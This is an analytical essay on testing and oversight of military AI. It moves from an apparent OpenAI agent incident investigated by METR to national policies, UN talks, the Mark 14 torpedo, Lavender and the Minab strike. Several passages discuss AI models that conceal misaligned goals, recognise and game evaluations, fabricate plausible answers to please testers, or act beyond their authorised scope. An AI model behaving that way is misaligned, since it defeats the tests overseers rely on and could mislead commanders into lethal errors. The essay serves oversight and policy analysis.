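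The number of agents also mattered. Only a small minority of those that OpenAI launched used the message board, but together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. Testing one copy of the target-finder would not show what a thousand copies might do on the same network. The Pentagon already uses agents at that scale in its offices. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that its GenAI.mil service had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. Most of them presumably do much less dangerous work than OpenAI's hackers, but the testing problem is similar.

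Testers could borrow an idea from the incident and set some impossible tasks, such as asking the target-finder to locate a headquarters in an area that has none. They would not need to see inside the model. A system that pursued the commander's purpose would report that it had found nothing, while one that had learned to please its evaluators might offer a plausible building. The test would catch only systems that misbehave openly, but it is easy to run, and a fabricated headquarters would matter a great deal in war.

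OpenAI's later experience shows that tests can find misalignment before release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The testers had checked whether the model stayed within its permissions as well as whether it did the job. A military acceptance test could do the same for a target-finder, for instance by checking whether it searched files its task did not require.

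This is good evidence that testing can sometimes detect misalignment. It is weaker evidence that testing is enough, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed in a way its developers could see, and no one can know how many models have passed by hiding their misalignment.

### What military practice could add

Independent testers would be one improvement. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it in and could remove non-public information from what METR published. METR admits it worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A government test office with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on being invited back. But it would answer to a department whose leaders may badly want the system.

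Armed forces are also good at staging realistic exercises, which can make a test harder to recognise. The Army could feed the target-finder recorded data from past operations, or mix unmarked test requests into a normal shift. If this cut the share of trials the target-finder recognised from 99% to 50%, 300 clean trials would reduce the chance of misalignment to 2.4% instead of 9.7%.

But the situations that matter most are the hardest to recreate in a test. No army can convincingly fake a major war for software that reads news reports and intercepted messages, and no commander would connect an untrusted system to live weapons to see what it did.

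Red teams look for a system's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour. This suits misalignment because a few well-chosen trials may reveal more than thousands of routine ones. Instead of attacking the AI from outside, a team like the one in DARPA's SABER programme could look for situations in which the AI works against its users. Its members would have to work out how a system with unwanted aims would behave, which is a new skill for people who have spent their careers anticipating enemy officers.

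Personnel vetting offers a looser guide. To clear someone for secret work, governments check the person's past, limit what the person can see and keep the clearance under review, rather than relying on one good interview. Senator Jim Banks wants more of this vetting for the people who build military AI. In October 2026 he warned the Pentagon that a malicious employee at an AI company could steal a model or plant a backdoor in it, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Pistillo and colleagues would extend the idea of an insider threat to the models themselves.

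The comparison supports giving an AI limited and revocable access, but vetting an AI differs from vetting a person in several ways. An applicant has decades of history and a career to lose, whereas a new model may have existed for only a few months. A disloyal clerk is one person, but every copy of a misaligned model may share the same goal. On the other hand, testers can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point and can, in principle, examine what happens inside it.

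### What the testers lack

To look inside a model, testers need its weights (its numerical parameters) and people skilled in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. If interpretability worked well enough, a tester might find a wrong goal before the model acted on it. Researchers cannot yet do this dependably for large models, so access to the weights would not be enough. But without that access, military testers could not use even the existing methods.

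Training records might be more useful in the short term. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigators to find the root causes of such behaviour, according to the news site The Decoder. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. A tester with only the finished model could not answer the first two questions. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a commander preparing an offensive would not have that time.

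Even with good access, investigators have a great deal of work to do. The METR investigation had about 1,300 records that included the agents' raw reasoning, and its three researchers spent six days in all at OpenAI. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the raw reasoning. The Pentagon would probably meet the same reluctance unless its contracts guaranteed access.

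The Pentagon is short of staff for much simpler work than testing an AI's goals. Its Responsible AI Division, which promotes the safe and lawful use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

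GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The division mostly helps other parts of the department instead of testing each system itself, so systems may still be tested despite its vacancies. But since it cannot fill posts for general guidance, it is unlikely to have interpretability specialists to spare.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is a good answer to officers who see safety work as a distraction, because a system that malfunctions is neither safe nor effective. The argument is less helpful for a misaligned system, which can be highly effective by every measure its testers use.

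Congress may require companies to disclose more. In October 2026, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to report who had access to a model's weights and training, and whether the model had evaded safeguards or taken unprompted autonomous actions. They would also have to report worrying conduct within seven days of finding it material, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

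The bill would address misalignment more directly than most weapons rules do. But as Vincent describes it, the Pentagon would learn who has access to the weights but would not receive them. The Pentagon would also depend on the companies to notice the behaviour. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a related programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to headings the committee published. The draft also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

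The White House is also working on voluntary channels. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Of these, only "other issues" would cover a model that pursued the wrong goal. The drafting may just be loose, but clearer wording would help companies decide what to report.

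### The assessment framework and the futures committee

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) already requires a Pentagon team led by the chief digital and AI officer to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The documentation rules could help most with detecting misalignment, if the team interprets them to include training records. The law does not mention concealed goals or evaluation awareness, though the team may add elements of its own.

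The timetable is slow for such a fast-moving technology:

- The Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026.
- The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027.
- The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

A system counts as "major" only if it is in operational use and has at least 500 users a year in the department, among other conditions. If only the corps commander's staff of 200 used the target-finder, the Pentagon would not have to assess it under this law, even if the system chose targets for a whole campaign. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warn that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. They also note that Congress set no thresholds for performance. The Pentagon could therefore complete every assessment on time without learning much about a model's goals.

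The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Pentagon to form a separate committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose how to evaluate and govern AI more advanced than any that now exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its remit includes how commanders would keep oversight of such a system and whether humans could override it. The two officials are well suited to this work because they can change what the services buy and test. But they are also among the busiest people in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

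There is little public sign that either body has begun work. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, although the Pentagon did not have to announce either. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of setting up the assessment team, but it can do so in private. Stanley, who is supposed to lead the team and sit on the committee, mentioned neither in his written statement of 14 May. His silence about the team means little because its deadline was still more than two weeks away, but the committee's deadline had passed six weeks earlier.

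Some members of Congress have kept up the pressure. Banks asked in March for a briefing on plans for the Pentagon committee, and an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a separate Pentagon initiative to prepare for AGI. The Pentagon committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of its report. Even if it started on time, it may have met only three or four times by then.

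## Are other countries' armed forces more cautious?

On paper, Britain and France restrict autonomous weapons more tightly than the United States does. China has proposed banning only an extreme kind, and Russia resists any binding limits. It is harder to find out what the four countries do in practice. Britain publishes the most. Its rules are strict in places but leave officials a lot of discretion.

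### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, applies to far more than weapons. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, language models for personnel work and tools that suggest courses of action, but not search engines or low-risk office software. JSP 936 would cover the corps commander's target-finder even if the software only advised, whereas Directive 3000.09 would not.

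British policy rests on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry has no list of forbidden systems, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system works and not on what it does. Each project instead goes through a process:

1. The team assesses the ethical risks at the start, and again if the project changes materially. It rates them on a scale from minor to critical.
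2. The rating decides who must approve the project. Individual organisations, such as the Army, deal with minor and moderate risks, and defence-wide committees deal with major ones. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers.
3. Developers keep separate sets of data for training, testing and verification. A separate team uses the verification data to check the model.
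4. After retraining, testers run regression tests as well as tests of the new behaviour.
5. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team rates the target-finder's risk as severe by itself but moderate when an officer checks each target. The project might then need approval only inside the Army. But an officer with 43 seconds for each target may catch very few mistakes, so the moderate rating could be too low.

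The ministry also accepts that nobody may be able to explain a neural network's individual decisions. It writes that "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and relies on testing to establish both. This approach is practical and works reasonably well for malfunctions, but it means accepting good performance in place of verified aims, as the erosion view predicts.

The directive came with an admission that it was in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a paper that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including how to manage the evidence.

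Each major UK defence organisation has now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. These officers must make sure that projects have proper assurance, and their organisations' boards report to the ministry every year. But the officers work for the organisations that want the AI, so they are less independent than the Pentagon's test office.

### Might Britain let AI choose targets?

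In early June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that British officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. The story came from a late May interview with Al Carns, the armed forces minister, in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Carns said that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and ministers had not announced a new rule.

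Carns could claim consistency because the policy is so flexible. In 2024 Britain told the UN it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. If officials decide that launching a missile towards an area is enough human involvement, the missile can find its own target there without counting as fully autonomous. Carns said some British missiles already work this way.

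In February 2026 the British government also began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying that the rules must suit "the current era of threat". Britain has since changed prime minister, but the direction looks the same. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that the defence investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August Britain also gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness alongside this spending.

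The pressure on safeguards is clearest in the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect British sensors, decision-makers and weapons. One of its principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The UK Defence Journal quotes an objection from a research report that safeguards by their nature slow things down. A well-designed check can save time later by preventing a failure, but a check that is not allowed to delay anything cannot stop a bad system. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, published by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, cites a report that insiders on Asgard, the Army's AI targeting programme, did not rule out letting the AI act independently if legal and ethical considerations changed.

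### France's line between full and partial autonomy

France has taken a different position. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, by which it meant weapons that can change their own rules of engagement and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and engage targets within limits a commander has set.

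Under that definition, the Army's loitering munition, which attacks any launcher of a given model inside a box on a map, would probably count as partially autonomous. The United States would call it autonomous and send it to senior review. So when France refuses "fully autonomous" weapons, it rules out less than an American reader might suppose. It does rule out a system that rewrites its own limits, which is one thing people fear a misaligned AI would do.

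France's procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, both buys and tests weapons. French forces have not fought a war like Ukraine's with such weapons, so France's position has come under little visible pressure so far.

### Chinese doubts and Chinese ambitions

China's stated rule is narrower still. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, it described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

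- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- their effects are indiscriminate;
- they can learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

The last of these describes a misaligned AI more closely than most Western rules do. But the definition covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

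Chinese experts are more worried about military AI than this narrow definition suggests. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined Chinese writing on the subject for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET, many had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They feared that it would start or escalate wars, kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops or perform worse in combat. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* adds that some worried about nuclear escalation.

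This is good evidence that Chinese specialists know the risks, but weaker evidence about what commanders will do. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 journal articles and did not survey officers. Articles about obstacles can also be bids for funding to overcome them. The work dates from June 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

The Chinese Communist Party's demand for control could work as a brake. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the party, which would have good reason to fear a machine that acted on its own initiative. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of AI decision-support systems. Faster advice is of little use to a brigade commander if only a few senior leaders may decide.

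But China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Chinese military writers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or cope with surprises. Software that suggests what to do is attractive to an army with that worry. Party leaders in Beijing may also want it, because they could use AI to watch more of the battlefield and leave less to officers they do not fully trust.

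The party's wish for control seems more likely to restrict weapons that fire on their own than AI that advises headquarters. The PLA's demand for AI fits this. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later CSET report cited by Shimabukuro (2026), found that this demand was wide-ranging, with a focus on command, surveillance and targeting. Inexperienced officers would be the least able to notice that such a system had ranked the wrong target first.

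In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities, but Oxford Analytica notes that a lack of transparency makes it hard to assess what the PLA can do. China publishes nothing like the US test office's reports, so outsiders cannot see how strictly it tests.

### What Russia has fielded

Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. It does not publish independent test reports, and much of its testing now takes place in combat.

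Russia fields drones that use AI. Its Lancet loitering munitions are widely used, and some reportedly have advanced computer vision, but the Financial Times calls the level of human involvement in their strikes unclear. The wreck of a drone that locked onto a target its operator chose may look much like the wreck of one that found its own target. CSIS's claim that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems therefore needs evidence of whether a person or the drone chose the target, not just evidence of the drone's equipment.

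Cole and Wilkinson cite a New York Times report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine caused by a weapon with no human involvement. If the report is right, Russia has used a fully autonomous weapon that killed people at least once. That would not show how often Russia does so, or whether commanders intended the drone to choose people as targets.

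### Where the UN talks stand

A treaty could in principle hold cautious and reckless militaries to the same rules. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

Supporters of a treaty had reasons for hope in 2026. On 4 September a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from that text. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

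The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Ukraine supported a binding protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua, even though autonomy helps its drones in the war it is fighting.

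The conference compromised by giving the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because governments have moved from discussing rules to drafting them but none has accepted a new limit.

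Even a binding agreement might do little about misalignment if it required only some human involvement. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would do more, because armies cannot reliably predict an AI whose aims they cannot verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to enforce either rule because a software update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous without changing its appearance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved even in past attacks.

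### Why the least cautious military may matter most

Without a common rule, each military's restraint binds only itself. Suppose that four militaries might each give dangerous power to a misaligned AI during the next decade, and that one such mistake anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Three of them are careful and have a 2% chance each of making it. The fourth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is:

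1 − 0.98^3 × 0.80 ≈ 25%

If all three careful militaries halved their risk, the total would fall only to about 22%, compared with about 15% if the fourth alone halved its risk. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why years of careful work in London or Paris might reduce the total risk less than a small change in the most reckless country.

The least cautious military adds its own risk and probably also raises everyone else's. Carns justified removing the human by pointing to adversaries, and Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. Pressure from adversaries seems to influence politicians more than it influences officers' own judgment. In Lushenko's experiment, senior American officers trusted an AI system about equally whether or not China or Russia had adopted it.

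A rival can have this effect without being reckless, as long as others believe that it is. Bresnick warns that it is hard to tell where the American and Chinese militaries each stand on AI. If Washington relaxes its checks because it imagines that Beijing has none, Chinese planners may take this as proof that they must hurry too.

The Chinese experts themselves make the serious counterargument that unreliable weapons harm the side that fields them. An army whose drones attack its own tanks will lose battles, and its rivals can learn from the failure without copying it. On this view, the least cautious military falls behind, so others don't have to become less cautious to keep up.

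An accident in May 2026 shows how such harm might arise. Two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil site hit one in Latvia, a NATO member that supports Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, one theory the Latvian military discussed was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. Whatever the cause, repeated strikes on friendly countries could endanger support that a country at war needs.

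The counterargument is strongest for failures that are frequent, visible and harmful to the army itself. It is weaker when the failures harm outsiders, such as the three civilians killed in July. It hardly applies to a misaligned AI that performs well, because that system would win battles for the side that trusted it and encourage rivals to do the same.

Recklessness also matters more when the AI is more capable. A cheap drone that chooses its own targets can kill the wrong people, but it cannot plan a campaign or copy itself onto a headquarters network. Russia may be less cautious with drones than the other countries here, but a military with stricter weapons rules could face a greater risk from misalignment if it gave a much more capable model access to its plans and networks.

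## What happens to these checks in war?

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults. The Navy needed 21 months of fighting to find and correct them all. The officers responsible for the torpedo were conservative, in that they resisted changing it, but they had hardly tested it.

*Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) traces the trouble to the 1920s. Battleships then had an outer hull that absorbed the blast of a torpedo striking the side. The Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the navy's weapons, therefore designed a secret exploder that would sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead under the keel. Money was short, so the bureau fired only two live torpedoes. One failed, but the bureau still declared the programme a success and began production. By the 95% standard behind the 3/n rule, one failure in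 two trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 97%. When the submarines' main task later changed from sinking battleships to sinking fragile merchant ships, the bureau kept the magnetic exploder, though a simpler one would probably have been enough.

Early in the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships. Captains reported that torpedoes ran under their targets, exploded early or hit without exploding. In January 1942 the bureau sent experts to Pearl Harbor. During an inspection, their leader set a gyroscope backwards and the officer preparing the torpedo noticed the mistake, but the leader's report still blamed the crews.

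Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, fired torpedoes at fishing nets in June 1942 and found that they ran 11 feet deeper than set. According to the Naval Submarine League, he risked his career by testing them without specific approval. The Bureau of Ordnance said he had balanced the torpedoes wrongly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. The bureau acknowledged the fault only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Fleet, wrote to its chief, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*.

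By the time of Lockwood's test, crews had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat without settling the question. A captain could see that a ship had not sunk, but not how deep the torpedo had run, and each fault hid the others. The last fault was in the contact exploder, which jammed when a torpedo struck squarely but worked after a glancing blow, so good aim made a dud more likely. The navy found the cause in August 1943 by firing torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii and sending a diver to recover a dud.

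Combat therefore showed that something was wrong long before it showed the cause. This is a problem for Project Agincourt's plan to choose systems partly by their results in combat. If the corps commander's target-finder kept ranking the enemy's headquarters too low, she might see only that the campaign was going slowly, which could have many other causes.

### Why war loosens checks

Skipping tests in war can be reasonable. Suppose that testing a new drone would take 26 weeks, and that troops without it lose five more soldiers a week. Waiting for the tests would then lead to 130 more deaths. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 200 soldiers before anyone corrected it, skipping the tests would lead to 20 deaths on average. A humane commander would skip them, but she would insist on them in peacetime, when nobody would die because of the delay.

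The answer changes if the fault could do much more damage. A 10% chance of 5,000 deaths means 500 deaths on average, so she should test. But she sees the harm from delay every week in her casualty lists, whereas the chance of a rare disaster is a guess that her superiors can dispute.

Rules usually allow for this reasoning. Directive 3000.09, for example, has a waiver for urgent military need, and officials are most likely to find such a need during a war. Armies also use combat as the test, sending new equipment to the front and buying more of whatever works. This is fast, but it exposes only the failures that someone notices.

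Staff shortages weaken checks even if no one changes the rules. If an army loses half its trained analysts but needs as many targets as before, each remaining analyst has half as much time per target, which makes automation bias more likely. Analysts have even less time when leaders want to strike before an enemy can disperse.

Armies at war also accept more losses, especially of cheap weapons. Gregory Allen is a former Pentagon official who helped design the current US policy on military AI. In Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), he says an AI-guided drone is probably less reliable than a Tomahawk cruise missile but costs a fraction as much. He adds that Russia has introduced AI faster because it worries much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire.

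### Why war can also tighten them

War gives troops evidence that no peacetime exercise can match, and they may act on it before their superiors do. According to NavWeaps, many submarine captains went to sea with the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, then switched it off once out of sight of land. They did this long before Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered it deactivated in June 1943. Ukrainian troops likewise made little use of the easily jammed American drones.

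Friendly fire can have a faster effect, because the victims belong to an organisation with the power to object. In 2003, the US Air Force took only weeks to restrain the Patriot missile system.

In all these cases, people could see that the machine had failed, and those it harmed could do something about it. But soldiers cannot discard a system whose faults they do not notice, and civilians on the other side cannot switch it off.

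### How Ukraine approves new weapons

Ukraine has rebuilt its approval process while fighting. In outline, a new drone goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer tests the drone and submits its technical documents to the defence ministry.
2. A military commission checks in trials whether the drone performs as the manufacturer claims.
3. The ministry gives it a stock number, a step called codification, and authorises troops to use it.
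4. State agencies can then buy it in quantity.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, approval could take a year or two. Ukrainian officials say that wartime reforms have cut this to weeks for many drones. Much of the reduction comes from shortening or omitting the state trials that used to establish whether a weapon would stay reliable over years of service. Omitting them makes sense for a drone that will probably fly once, soon after leaving the factory, because its long-term reliability hardly matters.

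Front-line units do much of the remaining testing. Brave1, a government body that supports defence start-ups, connects companies with units willing to try their products. In 2025 it invited foreign companies to send weapons for trials in combat. Volunteers also supply units with drones, which need not have gone through codification. Under a government scheme, units earn points for strikes they confirm on video and spend the points on equipment they choose, so more money goes to drones that hit their targets.

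This process exposes malfunctions well. A drone that loses its link or misses its target soon gets a bad reputation, and its maker can change it within days. Ukraine's system also avoids the worst feature of the Mark 14 programme, because no single bureau can protect a favourite design from users' complaints.

It is worse at exposing badly chosen targets. Video can confirm that a drone destroyed a vehicle, but a unit gains nothing by reporting that the vehicle belonged to a farmer. If a drone lost its link and found a target by itself, there might be no video at all. Developers are aware of such risks. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that one Ukrainian drone maker saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in a deadly American strike on an Iranian school.

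### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, the reported shortcuts were in choosing which people and buildings to bomb. The main accounts come from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. These accounts describe the Gospel, a system that recommended buildings as targets, and Lavender, which rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to an armed group.

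+972 reported in April 2024 that the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and judged the software right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use, about two weeks into the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, five officers could have approved all 37,000 names in a working week. The error rate is uncertain because it depends on whom the officers counted as a militant, and because someone the software identified through a phone might have given that phone to a relative.

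The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definition and the army's own rules.

In both accounts, software organised information about people and an analyst approved each target. The accounts differ on whether the software rated people and how effective a check the analyst's approval was. Outsiders have not been able to examine Lavender, so the 90% and 20-second figures rest on the officers' testimony.

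Later reporting strengthened the claim that the army had loosened its limits. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation found that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said they remained lawful.

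According to +972, the army tested Lavender before relying on it and found a 90% success rate. That might be excellent for a tool that suggests whom to investigate. The army's alleged mistake was to treat it as good enough for deciding whom to kill, with almost no investigation first.

### AI in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school shared a block with the Guard's naval buildings, which Just Security considers a lawful target. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe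 the strike on the school was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

American forces used AI widely in the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, drone and satellite pictures and intercepted communications, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do it. The Washington Post reported that Maven also generated and ranked targets. Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven, though The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets. Officials told ABC News that the Army sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the region, but that figure does not show how many the Army used or how autonomously they operated.

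There is no public finding that an AI chose the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes sources who blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists over many years. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

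Leaks from the Pentagon's investigation later complicated that account. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Over-reliance on AI is a fault in how people used the software and does not mean that the software picked the target.

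The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws on the same reporting to reconstruct what went wrong:

1. The school's building had once been part of the military compound. By 2019 an analyst had noticed signs of civilian use, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
2. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that entry passed into the planning process that used Maven.
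3. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 targets.
4. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site. Their confidence that it was military remained high throughout.
5. Nobody on Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed it. The team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Three sources told CNN that officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

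Having several reviewers gave less protection than it seemed to. If five people each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But if all five relied on the same database entry, they might be little more likely to catch it than one reviewer. A human in the loop helps only if that person has another source of information and time to consult it.

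The missing civilian-harm reviewers might have provided such a check. If each review took half an hour, ten people working 12-hour days could have checked 1,000 targets in just over four days. One person would have needed about six weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that soon after Hegseth took over the Pentagon in 2025, he drastically reduced the office that Congress had created to protect civilians. The cuts were therefore not a response to the pressures of war.

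Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures and builds them into how people make decisions. This fits the evidence better than blaming the software or the analysts alone. People with paper files could have made the same mistake about the same building. But suppose one database entry in 200 is badly out of date. An army that strikes 50 sites from the list would have about a one-in-four chance of hitting a wrong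 one, and an army that strikes 1,000 would expect to hit five.

Investigators may not know when AI played a part. After an earlier American strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command told Airwars that it could not determine whether AI had helped select the target. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology behind the targeting. An armed force that does not record when it uses AI cannot learn from combat whether the AI is making things worse.

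### Which checks came back

The Mark 14 ended up with stronger checks than it began with. The bureau had neglected live testing years before the war, and submariners brought it back because they were risking their lives to fire weapons that did not work. NavWeaps reports that magnetic exploders were still distrusted 30 years after the war, which was probably longer than the evidence justified.

Ukraine has not brought back its long state trials, but it is still at war. Reports from the front have partly replaced the trials, and may be the better check for drones that fail visibly. Once the fighting stops, nobody will be testing Ukraine's weapons daily against an enemy, and the country will have to decide whether those it approved in weeks should stay in service for decades.

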